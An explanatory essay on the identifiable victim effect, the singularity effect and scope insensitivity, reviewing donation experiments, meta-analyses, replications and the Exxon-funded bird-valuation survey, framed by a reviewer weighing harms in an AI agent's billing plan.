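# Identified victims, statistical victims and harms spread thinly over many people

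## Identified people, statistical people and harms spread thinly

The identifiable victim effect is the claimed tendency of people to give more help to a particular person already identified as the one in need than to people with the same need who are known only as a number or a risk. Psychologists and economists often mention it together with a second claim, that people respond only weakly to how many others a harm reaches, so that two hundred deaths trouble them hardly more than twenty. The claims are separate, and the evidence for the second is much better than the evidence for the first. Both matter wherever a few people decide on behalf of many, as in charities, hospitals and regulatory agencies. They now also matter in offices where someone must approve the plans of AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

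Suppose such an agent proposes a change to a company's billing system. The reviewer, who reads the plan or a summary of it and decides whether it goes ahead, finds two harms in the summary. One customer, whose name and photograph are in the file, will lose $10,000. A million other customers will lose a dollar each. Which harm will weigh more in the reviewer's decision, and which should weigh more?

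### Schelling's distinction

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished a known individual's life from a statistical life in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) quotes its best-known passage. In it, a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and strangers flood the post office with small change. But when people hear that without a sales tax Massachusetts hospitals will decline and cause "a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths", hardly anyone weeps or writes a cheque.

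Schelling's main subject was not sympathy but how a government should value a project that makes death slightly less frequent. He needed a way to avoid the question of what a human life is worth, which had already embarrassed economists once. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, describes how analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force, computed the best way to bomb the Soviet Union. They gave the lives of the aircrews zero weight because nobody seemed able to put a figure on them. The resulting plan used large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, which infuriated the generals, many of whom were former pilots.

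Schelling avoided putting a value on lives by valuing changes in risk instead. In Banzhaf's example of a city of a million people, cleaner air cuts each resident's risk of early death by only 1 in 500,000, but the city can expect two fewer deaths. If each resident would pay $20 for that reduction (an invented figure), the city would pay $20 million for two deaths avoided, or $10 million per "statistical life". According to Banzhaf (2020), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL), Part III*, Schelling asked "Worth to whom?" and answered "to the people who may die".

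An identified victim is a particular person whom we already know to be the one harmed, even if we have no name or photograph. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), the philosopher Norman Daniels counts someone lying injured in a wrecked car at a given street corner as an identified victim, even if nobody knows who it is. A statistical victim is a person who will suffer harm but whom nobody can yet identify.

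### Four contrasts under one label

In 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas, and the public sent her family more than $700,000. Writers on this subject nearly always tell the story, and usually add that the same money could have saved hundreds of children through preventive care. But the story is a poor test of any one explanation, because Jessica differed from those children in at least four ways.

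It is hard to vary only whether a person is identified, since almost anything that identifies a person also tells us something about them. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, did this with a fundraising letter for Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. Some readers learned that the charity had already chosen which of four families would get the house, while others learned that it would choose later. Neither group learned which family.

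Victims can differ in number as well as in whether they are identified. A child in a well and eight children in a flooded cave are all identified victims and differ only in number. Many experiments compare one named child with famine statistics, which changes both identity and number. In *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity*, Cryder and Loewenstein use "identifiable victim effect" for two comparisons: one identified victim against a group, and one identified victim against a single victim who has not yet been determined.

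Harms also differ in whether they are certain or only risked. Jenni and Loewenstein isolate this difference with two stories about yoghurt. In one, ten contaminated pots have gone out among about a thousand buyers, and ten people are certain to die unless someone finds and treats them, though nobody knows who they are. In the other, each of a thousand buyers has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal allergy, so the best estimate is ten deaths, but the true number may be higher or lower.

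The remaining contrast is between concentrated and dispersed harm. A concentrated harm falls heavily on a few people; a dispersed harm is small for each person and large in total because many people bear it. The reviewer's two lines show the arithmetic:

- One person loses $10,000, for a total of $10,000.
- A million people lose $1 each, for a total of $1,000,000.

Taking a dollar from each of a million customers causes 100 times the total loss of taking $10,000 from one customer. Calculating the larger total requires aggregation, which means adding up harms to different people, and aggregation needs a defence. Losing $10,000 may ruin someone, while losing a dollar may go unnoticed. But the single loss is worse only if each dollar of it matters more than 100 times as much as a dollar taken from one of the million. That may be true if the customer who loses $10,000 is poor enough.

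Whether a harm is dispersed is a separate question from whether its victims are statistical. If a bank overcharges a million customers by a dollar each, the harm is widely dispersed, but every victim is identified because the bank has their account numbers. A firm that will dismiss one employee by lottery next month is planning a concentrated harm to a statistical victim. Dispersed risks of death are an awkward middle case. The cleaner air in Banzhaf's city is worth very little to any one resident beforehand, but without it two more people die, on average. By contrast, none of the bank's customers loses more than a dollar.

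Even careful definitions mix identity with the probability and severity of harm. For example, Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015), in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, describe a stronger inclination to help people "identified as at high risk of great harm".

Jenni and Loewenstein thought it mattered which of the differences between identified and statistical victims changes how people respond, and they tried to test those differences separately. In the second of their two studies, they also checked that the differences had an effect when combined. Visitors at Pittsburgh airport imagined running a hospital and turning down either an experimental treatment for a child with acute lead poisoning or a screening programme for all local children. Each had a 0.1 per cent chance of saving a life, and in each case a child then died. People said they would feel more responsible for the child whose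 treatment they had turned down.

When Jenni and Loewenstein varied the ingredients separately, only the share of the people at risk who could be saved mattered in both of their studies. Describing the victim in detail had no reliable effect, with or without a photograph, and neither did acting after the dangerous event rather than before it. Of 86 people who rated road-safety programmes, 44 gave a higher rating to saving all 25 who die each year at one interchange than to saving 25 of the 50,000 who die nationwide; 13 did the reverse. The second study found the same pattern, but it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Jenni and Loewenstein concede that a programme that saves 25 out of 25 may simply sound more effective. They also point out that the reference group is often a matter of framing, because a writer could relate the deaths from almost any hazard to either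 a small group or a large one. Anyone who drafts a summary is therefore choosing a reference group, perhaps without noticing.

### Words for weak responses to numbers

Several terms describe how help or concern changes with identity and with numbers. They sound alike and predict different things.

| Term | What varies | What the claim predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim effect | Whether the victim is identified | More help for an identified victim than for statistical victims in the same need |
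| Singularity effect | Identification, for one victim and for a group | Identification raises help only when there is one victim |
| Scope insensitivity | The number affected | Nearly the same valuation when the number is many times larger |
| Psychophysical numbing | The total at risk, while the number saved stays fixed | A lower value on the same lives saved as the total grows |
| Compassion fade | The number of victims | Sympathy or help falls as the number rises |

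"Psychic numbing" is the broader claim that feeling fails to grow with numbers.

Economists measure sensitivity to size with elasticity, the percentage change in a valuation for a 1 per cent change in the size of the impact. If elasticity has a constant value *e*, multiplying the impact by 100 multiplies the valuation by 100 to the power *e*. With an elasticity of 1, the response is proportional and the valuation becomes 100 times larger. At 0.5 it grows tenfold, at 0.1 it grows by about 60 per cent, and at 0 it does not change. Scope insensitivity is an elasticity close to zero, and compassion fade, if it happens, is a negative one. A reviewer with an elasticity of 0.1 would have valued the million-dollar loss only about 60 per cent above the ten-thousand-dollar loss, although it is 100 times larger.

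### One option alone, or two side by side

People can judge an option by itself (separate evaluation), as a donor does when reading a single appeal letter, or compare it with others (joint evaluation). Their judgments may differ between the two. *Choice-justifications after allocating resources in helping dilemmas* describes a joint evaluation, in which a donor divides money between a project with a named and pictured victim and a similar project without one.

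The yoghurt stories show why the format matters. When people rated the stories one at a time, with other questions in between, 26 gave the certain deaths more importance, 6 gave the uncertain ones more, and 54 rated them equal. When other people compared the stories directly, 11 favoured the certain deaths, 8 favoured the uncertain ones, and 19 rated them equal. This suggests that the preference for certain deaths was a gut response that people did not stand by when they saw the options together, but the evidence is modest because the difference between the two formats was only marginally significant. The preference for saving 25 out of 25 persisted in direct comparison, with 21 people for it, 3 against and 17 undecided, so people apparently meant it.

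Joint evaluation also bears on what kind of error, if any, the identifiable victim effect is. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) argue in *Sympathy and callousness* that a life has no correct price, so nobody can show that donors give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones. Donors can still be inconsistent, which is easiest to detect when they consider both cases together.

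### Reading the effect sizes

Experimenters usually check first whether a result is statistically significant. By convention, this means that a difference at least as large would occur less than one time in twenty if there were no real effect. Significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect. The most common measure of size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly how far a typical person is from the average).

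In Small and Loewenstein's laboratory experiment, for example, students who had kept a $10 stake could share it with a student who had lost theirs. Those who drew the loser's number before deciding gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it afterwards. Dividing the $1.30 difference by the pooled standard deviation of about $2.19 gives a *d* of 0.59. The donations did not quite follow a bell curve, but if they had, a random student who drew the number before deciding would have given more than a random student who drew it afterwards about 66 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Psychologists by convention treat a *d* of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

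The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. Among donors who saw a picture of a starving girl, Small and colleagues found a correlation of .55 between how strongly people felt and how much they gave. Squaring it gives .30, the share of the variation in giving that goes along with variation in feeling. The correlations in the other three groups were between .33 and .39. Small and colleagues take the difference as a hint that feeling drives giving especially when the victim is identified, but with roughly thirty people in a group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Researchers also use *r* for the difference between two groups. In that case a small *r* is about half the corresponding *d*, so an *r* of .05 means a *d* of about 0.1.

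In the same study, participants gave an average of $2.12 to the identified girl and $1.21 to statistical victims. Partial eta squared for identification, which is the share of variation it accounts for once the other factors in the experiment are set aside, was .06. That corresponds to a *d* of nearly 0.5, a larger effect than 6 per cent might suggest.

A Bayes factor measures how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. If someone thought an effect and no effect equally likely, a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of the effect should lead them to put the odds of an effect at 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. A factor of 1 means that the data favour neither hypothesis, and a factor of 1/10 is fairly strong evidence that there is no effect. This makes Bayes factors useful when an experiment finds nothing, because a non-significant result alone does not show whether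 there is no effect or too little data. The Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researcher assumed in advance.

Small early studies tend to overstate effects, even when no one cheats. With 38 people in each group, about the size of the $10 experiment, a difference must reach a *d* of roughly 0.46 to count as significant on a standard test. If the true value is 0.2, only about one such study in seven will reach significance, and any that does so in the right direction must report an effect more than twice the real one. If journals prefer positive findings and researchers leave the other six studies unpublished (publication bias), the published record will consist of overestimates. A meta-analysis, which averages over many studies, will also overstate the effect unless the analysts can correct for the missing ones.

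The remedy is to replicate the experiment on new people, preferably far more of them, with the analysis fixed in advance. An experiment needs nearly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2. Small and Loewenstein's Habitat letter went to 234 people in all, and its *d* works out at about 0.26, less than half the figure from their 76 students. The settings differ too much for the comparison to prove anything, but the drop is in the direction one would expect from the arithmetic.

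## One named child against millions: the donation experiments and their replications

Most experiments on identified victims follow a similar procedure. An experimenter pays someone a few dollars for an unrelated task, gives them an appeal for help and an envelope, and counts the money they return in it. Different people read different versions of the appeal, and the researchers compare the average gifts. The comparison is more reliable when the versions match closely, and they matched most closely in the earliest of these experiments.

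### A number drawn before or after

In Small and Loewenstein's money game, students sat in cubicles facing away from one another, and those who had kept their $10 drew the number of a student who had lost theirs. Nobody found out who had which number, so students who drew before deciding how much to give knew no more about the loser than those who drew afterwards. Drawing first raised the average gift by about 60 per cent. It hardly changed how many students gave something, but 46 per cent of those who drew first gave away at least half of their money, compared with 19 per cent of the others.

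Small and Loewenstein tested a Habitat for Humanity appeal at Pittsburgh's airport and shopping centres. They paid people five $1 bills for a survey, then gave them the charity's letter. The average gift was $2.93 when the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 when it had yet to choose. This time more people also gave something when the family had been chosen, 70 per cent compared with 57 per cent when it had not.

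These two experiments are hard to improve on as tests of identification alone, but the evidence they provide is weak. The *p*-value, the probability used to judge statistical significance, was .02 in the game and .05, the conventional limit, in the field. The game's design was also flawed because Small and Loewenstein assigned whole sessions of students to one version or the other but analysed the students individually. A generous mood in one session could therefore be mistaken for an effect of drawing the number.

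### Rokia and the famine figures

Small and colleagues used a much stronger form of identification. They approached people sitting alone around a university in Pennsylvania, paid them $5 for a survey about technology products, and gave them a letter from the charity Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave figures for the food crisis in southern Africa and Ethiopia, including more than three million children short of food in Malawi, three million Zambians facing hunger, and over 11 million Ethiopians in need of immediate help.

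Half of the 121 people in the first study read a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect before they read the letter. Among those who had no lesson, Rokia received $2.83 on average and the statistical victims $1.17. This gap is much wider than the one between the overall averages of $2.12 and $1.21, which combine people with and without the lesson. If the spread of gifts was about the same in all the groups, the gap without the lesson corresponds to a *d* of nearly 0.9, which is conventionally a large effect.

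But even if the gap is real, one cannot attribute it to identification, because the two appeals differed in several ways. Donors could see Rokia's face. She is one person rather than millions, and she is a child, whereas most of the figures cover whole populations. Her letter also states that "Any money that you donate will go to Rokia" and that her life will be better for it, while people who read the figures learned only that their money would go towards relieving a food crisis. A couple of dollars can plausibly help one girl but cannot noticeably help 11 million Ethiopians. Small and colleagues concede that this "drop in the bucket" feeling may have contributed to the gap.

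The more original part of the paper tests how thinking about this difference affects giving. Before donating, some participants received a lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics, with Jessica McClure, the child who fell down a well, as the example. The lesson cut the average gift to Rokia by more than half and barely changed the gift to the statistical victims, so giving became more consistent only because Rokia received less.

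| Study | Condition | Gift to Rokia | Gift to statistical victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| 1 | Lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| 3 | One letter alone | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| 3 | Rokia's letter with the famine figures added | $1.43 | – |
| 4 | Arithmetic questions first | $1.19 | $1.54 |
| 4 | Questions about feelings first | $2.34 | $1.45 |

Small and colleagues realised afterwards that the wording of the lesson might have given people a hint, because someone who reads that donors react "more strongly" to specific people may take it to mean too strongly. In their second study, all 99 people had the lesson, but for half of them it said that donors react less strongly to statistics. Neither the wording nor the type of victim made a reliable difference, and the four average donations all lay between $1.00 and $1.43. The study addresses the hint in the wording,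 but it doesn't rule out that people resent being shown a single child when they have just learned how effectively this gets donors to give.

The third study gave its 159 participants no lesson. Some read Rokia's letter with the famine figures added. Their money would still go to Rokia, but they gave 40 per cent less than people who read about her alone. One explanation is that the figures made donors trust their sympathy less. Another is that the figures made donors see Rokia as one of millions of victims rather than the only one. Jenni and Loewenstein had found this reference-group effect in their own studies.

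The fourth study left out both the lesson and the figures. Before reading one of the two letters, 165 people answered a page of questions. Some did sums, such as working out how many feet an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. Others described their feelings, such as giving one word for what they felt on hearing the word "baby". Rokia received about half as much after the sums as after the questions about feelings, while gifts to the statistical victims hardly differed. So a calculating frame of mind seems to be enough to lower the gift to Rokia, even without new information about famine or donors. There was no group without questions, so the questions about feelings might have raised the gift rather than the sums lowering it. But the $2.34 Rokia received after the questions about feelings is close to what people gave her in the other studies without any intervention, which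 suggests that the sums lowered the gift.

This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The interactions in the first and fourth studies (the finding that the treatment affected gifts to Rokia but not to the statistical victims) have *p*-values of roughly .02 and .03, and the groups were small. For the fourth study, the paper gives the same test statistic for two comparisons but with different *p*-values, so at least one figure is a misprint. Small and colleagues think that Rokia gets more because people feel more for her, but in the first study, people's ratings of how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt did not differ reliably between the two letters.

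If the result holds, the lesson made people's giving more consistent, but less money reached hungry people. Small and colleagues suggest that the effect may be part of a "second best" arrangement, in which pictures of single children lead donors to send some aid to the wrong place but raise more of it than any other appeal would. They also doubt that thinking always makes people less generous. In a study they cite, people decided whether to subsidise drugs for AIDS patients, some of whom they might blame for their infection. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives gave less to the patients they blamed. Liberals who had time to think gave those patients as much as they gave other patients.

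### One sick child or eight

The comparison using Rokia's letter varies both whether the victim is identified and how many victims there are. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied the two separately. Students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem read about a child, or a group of eight children, who would die unless someone raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. The sum was the same for one child as for eight, and it would save everyone in the story or nobody, so the proportion saved did not vary. Kogut and Ritov cut the individual photographs from a group portrait of eight children, so the single children were, on average, exactly as appealing as the group.

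In the first experiment, 247 students said how much they would give. For one child, they offered an average of 47 shekels with no details, 26 if they knew the child's age, 73 if they knew the age and name, and 84 if they also saw a photograph. For eight children, they offered an average of between 43 and 47 shekels whatever they knew. Only adding the photograph made a reliable difference compared with no details. The increase with just an age and name was not reliable.

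Kogut and Ritov also use the singularity effect to explain why an earlier study by Jenni and Loewenstein found that vivid details about a victim made no reliable difference. Participants in that study judged several victims in a row, which Kogut and Ritov suspect is rather like looking at a group.

*The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) reports the same pattern with real money. The study's 153 students had just earned 20 shekels each and could give away any of it. They gave 10.71 shekels to one identified child and 6.59 to one unidentified child. A group of eight identified children received 5.03, less than half of what one identified child received alone.

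Kogut and Ritov tested whether students gave more for the single child because they thought that child needed the money more, since eight families can raise 1.5 million shekels more easily than one. They asked 166 other students how likely the appeal was to reach its target, and the answers were much the same in every version. They also asked 67 students to make hypothetical donations when the drug cost 200,000 shekels per child, so that saving eight children cost eight times as much. Students still offered more for the one child than for the eight (39 shekels against 28).

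In the real-money experiment, the eight *unidentified* children received 8.17 shekels, reliably more than the eight identified ones. Kogut and Ritov had predicted that identifying a group would not affect donations, and they call this result surprising. In all four of their experiments that varied both number and identity, students gave the group less on average when they had the children's names and photographs than when they had no details. But one of these drops was less than a shekel, and only the one in the real-money experiment was reliable. So a good part of the gap between one identified child and eight comes from an unexplained fall in gifts to the eight. Without that fall, the single child would have been ahead by 10.71 shekels to 8.17.

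### What changes when people see both

Kogut and Ritov next tested whether people still prefer to help one child when they can see the alternative. The 185 students again had 20 shekels each, and all the children had names and photographs. The single child was not part of the group, which now had seven members, so choosing that child did not imply that the others' lives were worth nothing.

As before, students who saw only one appeal gave more to the child than to the group, an average of 9.50 shekels against 5.60. Students who saw both appeals side by side, and could give to either or both, gave 2.45 to the child and 3.04 to the group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 37 who gave anything, 20 split their money equally. When other students could give to only one of the two appeals, the preference reversed, with 45 per cent giving to the group and 23 per cent to the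 child. About a third gave nothing.

So the single child's advantage disappeared once people could see whom they were passing over. The reviewer of the billing plan, who sees the one customer and the million customers in the same summary, is more like these students than like someone reading a single charity letter. Students who saw both appeals also gave less in total (5.49 shekels when they could divide the money, 7.58 when they had to choose) than other students gave to the one child alone. As with Rokia and the famine figures, more information about need led to smaller gifts.

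### Distress and the single person

The main explanation for these results is emotional. After 112 students had said how much they would give, Kogut and Ritov asked them how far the story had left them "worried, upset and sad". On a scale from 1 to 7, students who read about the one identified child scored 5.3, compared with 4.0 for the one unidentified child and 4.4 for a group of eight, identified or not. More distressed students also tended to offer more. When Kogut and Ritov controlled for distress, the interaction between number and identity weakened, as it should if distress is part of the cause.

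But the correlation between distress and giving was only .30 in that experiment and .23 in another with real money, so distress was associated with between 5 and 9 per cent of the variation in gifts. People may also report being upset because they have just offered 100 shekels. In the experiment with real money, participants answered the questions about feelings first and the result was similar, which makes this explanation slightly less likely.

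A more serious difficulty is that the emotion that varies with the offers changes from one experiment to another. In both of these experiments, Kogut and Ritov also asked about "sympathy and compassion", and the answers did not depend on number or identity. Yet sympathy did rise and fall with the offers in a further experiment, which asked 227 students what they would give to gifted children who needed money for a special study programme. When the child came from a poor family, students offered an average of 80 shekels for one identified child and 21 for one unidentified child. When the story did not mention poverty, the averages were 27 and 23. Kogut and Ritov conclude that the effect needs a victim in real need. However, the test of that conclusion just missed statistical significance, and the offers in the group averaging 80 shekels varied so much (the standard deviation was 158 shekels)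 that a few very generous students could have produced that average.

Kogut and Ritov draw on research about how people form impressions to explain why one person might be more distressing than eight. People expect an individual to be a coherent unit, with traits that fit together, and expect less unity from a group. They therefore work harder to combine what they learn about one person, judge faster and with more confidence, and remember more afterwards. On this account, people combine a name, an age and a face into an impression of a person when the details belong to one child, but not when they belong to eight. The idea is plausible and would explain why details help only the single child. But Kogut and Ritov did not measure whether students saw the children as units, so their experiments support the idea only in that the donations are consistent with it. It also does not explain why details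 should make people give *less* to a group.

### The average over many studies

These experiments were all small, usually with around thirty people per version of the story. In *The identifiable victim effect*, a meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley (2016) combined the published and unpublished results they could find, 41 in all. The average effect was an *r* of .05, or a *d* of about 0.1. If that is right, a random person who reads the identified appeal will give more than a random person who reads the other appeal about 53 times in 100. An experiment would need nearly 1,600 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference.

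Lee and Feeley found that the effect was reliable mainly under favourable conditions: a single victim, a photograph of a child, poverty, a need that was not the victim's own fault, and a request for money. They identified these conditions by sorting the same studies after the results were known, so the list may be less useful to charities than it seems. The conditions also closely match Rokia's letter. If small studies of photographed poor children exaggerated the effect, photographs, children and poverty would appear on the list for that reason alone.

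There are signs that this happened. The three studies in the meta-analysis with the most statistical power all found effects close to zero, and one of them, with 12,802 participants, found an *r* of .004. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data with a method that tries to correct for publication bias. The method fits many statistical models to the same results, which differ in whether they assume a real effect and whether they assume that journals filter out disappointing findings. It then averages over the models, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. Maier and colleagues found moderate evidence of publication bias and an average effect of *r* = .002. The Bayes factor was 14.93 in favour of no effect, which means that someone who began with even odds should end up about 94 per cent confident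 that there is no effect.

Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a critique of the method in general, argues that an estimate near zero is not in itself evidence of no effect, because the averaging pulls the number down. If the models without an effect receive 94 per cent of the weight, and the others put the effect at .03, the average is about .002, although none of the models gives that value. I think the objection is right about how to read the average, so .002 should not be taken as a measurement. The objection applies less to the Bayes factor, which compares the two kinds of model directly, although the Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the analysts expected. Even an *r* of .03 would be a tiny effect.

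### Running the experiments again

A meta-analysis can only rework old data, so Maier and colleagues also repeated the study by Small and colleagues with new participants. An effect should have been likely to appear, since the original study had nearly everything on Lee and Feeley's list. They found none. Partial eta squared was .000, with a 95 per cent interval whose upper limit was .003, according to FORRT's replication atlas, a public register of attempts to repeat published findings. That upper limit corresponds to a *d* of about 0.11, compared with nearly 0.5 in the original.

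Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, also repeated Kogut and Ritov's 112-student experiment. They analysed answers from 1,835 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The story was the same, with the drug priced at $500,000, and the photographs were Kogut and Ritov's. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give. The replication kept the original four versions and added four in which the identified children were explicitly American or Russian.

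Participants offered about as much for one child as for eight, and about as much for identified children as for unidentified ones. The combination of number and identification made no difference either. Distress, which was supposed to drive the effect, also did not clearly vary with either factor or their combination. The only clear difference was that participants offered less for the Russian children than for the American ones (*d* = 0.24).

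### Could the replications have missed it?

Defenders of the original finding can point to several differences between the two experiments, but both used imaginary money, as did the earlier experiment with 247 students. If the effect appeared with imaginary money in Jerusalem, imaginary money cannot explain why it failed to appear online when Majumder and colleagues repeated the experiment with American participants. That explanation would be more plausible for the Rokia experiment, because Small and colleagues handed out real dollar bills.

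The $5 limit is a better objection, and Majumder and colleagues raise it themselves. Kogut and Ritov's students could name any sum, but the Americans could offer at most $5, and about 36 per cent of those who read about identified American children offered all of it. A more moving story cannot raise the offers of people who are already at the limit. Still, Small and colleagues found their large differences under the same limit, and so did Small and Loewenstein with the Habitat letter, where almost half of the people in one group gave the full $5. Majumder and colleagues also detected the lower offers for Russian children despite the limit. An effect of the size that Kogut and Ritov reported should have been visible too.

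People who do online tasks for pay may read carelessly, but these participants noticed that the children were Russian, which careless readers would have missed. The difference in country is harder to dismiss. Kogut and Ritov warned that their effect might hold only for victims from the donor's own group, and a sick Israeli child may be closer to an Israeli student than a sick American child is to an American stranger. Majumder and colleagues answer that an effect found only among certain students matters much less than the one described in textbooks.

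The remaining objection, which may be the strongest, is that Majumder and colleagues slightly distorted the photographs so that nobody could recognise the children. In Kogut and Ritov's first experiment, the photograph was the only detail that made a reliable difference, so distorting it weakens the manipulation being tested. The result for the Russian children doesn't answer this objection, because participants learned the children's nationality from the text. A replication with the original pictures, real money and no upper limit on donations would settle the matter better than further argument.

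Neither replication repeated the 2003 experiments with the drawn number and the Habitat family, so the replication results don't apply to them. Those experiments remain the best evidence that identification matters on its own, but with *p*-values of .02 and .05 the evidence is weak. For appeals in general, the larger samples suggest an effect between zero and a *d* of 0.1.

### Other victims, other choices

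Support for the singularity effect is also weak outside the usual charity appeal. In *Influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, participants decided how to allocate vaccines. Identifying a single person had no effect or a negative one in two of three experiments, while identifying a group had a more stable positive effect, which is roughly the reverse of the singularity effect. Where identification reduced help, the process data pointed to emotional reactance, the resistance people feel when something seems to be pushing them.

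*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) separates two forms of the effect that most earlier work had blurred. In the weak form, people prefer saving three identified patients to saving three unidentified ones, so the preference doesn't change how many are saved. In the strong form, they prefer saving one identified patient to saving three unidentified ones, so two fewer people get help. Erlandsson tested both forms, once with children who had cancer and once with COVID-19 patients, as part of ten studies with 9,187 participants. Some participants judged one project alone, others rated and funded two projects side by side, and others had to choose one.

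Erlandsson's participants did not prefer saving fewer identified lives to saving more statistical lives. They did prefer saving fewer people now to saving more later, so the studies could detect a willingness to sacrifice numbers. His explanation is that most people do not think a name and a face should make someone count for more. If so, identification may sway people who see only one option, but it is a poor justification for saving fewer people when both options are shown together.

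### Favouring the one, or ignoring the number

Majumder and colleagues suggest that their null result may show donors ignoring the number of children. Their participants favoured neither the single child nor the group of eight, although the same $500,000 would have saved eight times as many lives in the group. Kogut and Ritov had noticed the same thing in the first experiment of the original study, where students offered about as much for one child as for eight, averaged across the levels of detail. They called it "quantity neglect".

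This is a different claim from both the singularity effect and compassion fade, and it fits the replications better than either. But equal gifts are weak evidence that people value one life and eight lives equally. Both appeals needed the same total, so a donor who gives what she considers a fair share of it would give the same to each. Another donor may have decided that she can spare three dollars for sick children today. To find out whether people ignore numbers, researchers have to ask them what the whole outcome is worth and increase its size by much more than a factor of eight.

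## Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand: what people say they would pay

In May and June 1991, recruiters in two Atlanta-area shopping malls asked 1,205 people to read a booklet about ducks and geese that die when they land on ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States. The booklet said that a new regulation could make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and that oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. The shoppers then had to say "what is the most that your household would agree to pay each year" for the nets. Each shopper saw only one estimate of how many birds the nets would save a year, which was about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

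*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports average answers of $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in all three groups.

| Birds saved each year | Share of all birds on the flyway, as worded | Usable answers | Average | Average with outliers kept | Average without the top and bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | 288 | $80 | $162 | $47 |
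| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | 286 | $78 | $127 | $63 |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | 281 | $88 | $134 | $62 |

The averages depend a good deal on which answers are included. Desvousges and colleagues excluded 350 of the 1,205 respondents. Of these, 206 gave no number, and 95 offered nothing because they effectively rejected the question, saying, for example, that their household should not have to pay. The other 49 failed a check against income or were statistical outliers, nearly always because they had named a very large sum. On average, people offered less for 200,000 birds than for 2,000 when the outliers were included, but about a third more when the extremes at both ends were removed.

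In the main figures, 100 times as many birds raised the average offer by 10 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.02. Individual answers varied so much that, judging by the published standard deviations, the true elasticity could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.1. The results are therefore compatible with no increase in the average offer or an increase of about half, but not with anything close to a proportional increase.

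### Why the price of a duck mattered

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Under American law, whoever spills oil has to pay for the damage to natural resources. A federal court ruled the same year that this could include the loss to people who would never visit the place but cared that it existed, if that loss could be measured reliably. No market price reflects such a loss, so economists ask people what they would pay to prevent it, a method called contingent valuation. After the spill, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues surveyed a national sample of American households about preventing another one like it. They describe the survey in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003).

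Exxon paid for the bird study. William Desvousges and colleagues worked at the Research Triangle Institute, a non-profit research organisation, and knew that their results might end up in court. Team member Kevin Boyle wrote in 2010 that Exxon put no pressure on them and did not guide their choice of questions. Desvousges, however, remembers that they were responding to a list of research ideas from the company. He also remembers expecting the survey to pass such a simple test. The sponsor's interest is a good reason to check the design carefully, and readers can, because the team published the full questionnaire and the results under several ways of cleaning the data.

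The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for oil-spill damages, asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys give reliable figures. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, point out that with 100 million US households, even modest answers produce enormous totals. If every household paid the shoppers' $80, the country would spend $8 billion a year to save 2,000 birds, or $4 million per bird. At $88 for 200,000 birds, it would spend $44,000 per bird. The shoppers were not a representative sample, and nobody meant to use their answers as a damage estimate. But if a real damage survey showed the same pattern, a company would owe almost as much for a small spill as for a catastrophe.

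The panel found the bird result very striking, and it set a condition that still shapes this field. It would judge a survey unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" (quoted in Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016, *On the adequacy of scope test results*). Economists check for this with a scope test, in which they ask separate groups about harms of different sizes and see whether the answers rise with the size. According to *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?*, the panel treated this test as part of the burden of proof on anyone who runs such a survey.

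### What the shoppers may have been pricing

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had doubted these surveys since the 1980s, later suggested with colleagues that the sum people name depends on a mental image. Someone who reads about birds dying in oil pictures one exhausted bird with soaked feathers, then names a sum that seems to match how upset they feel. The number of birds has almost no effect because the picture is the same for 2,000 as for 200,000. If this is right, people should offer more when the bird they picture is more pitiful, but not when more birds are dying. The flat averages fit this idea, but they fit other ideas equally well, and Desvousges and colleagues did not ask what people had pictured.

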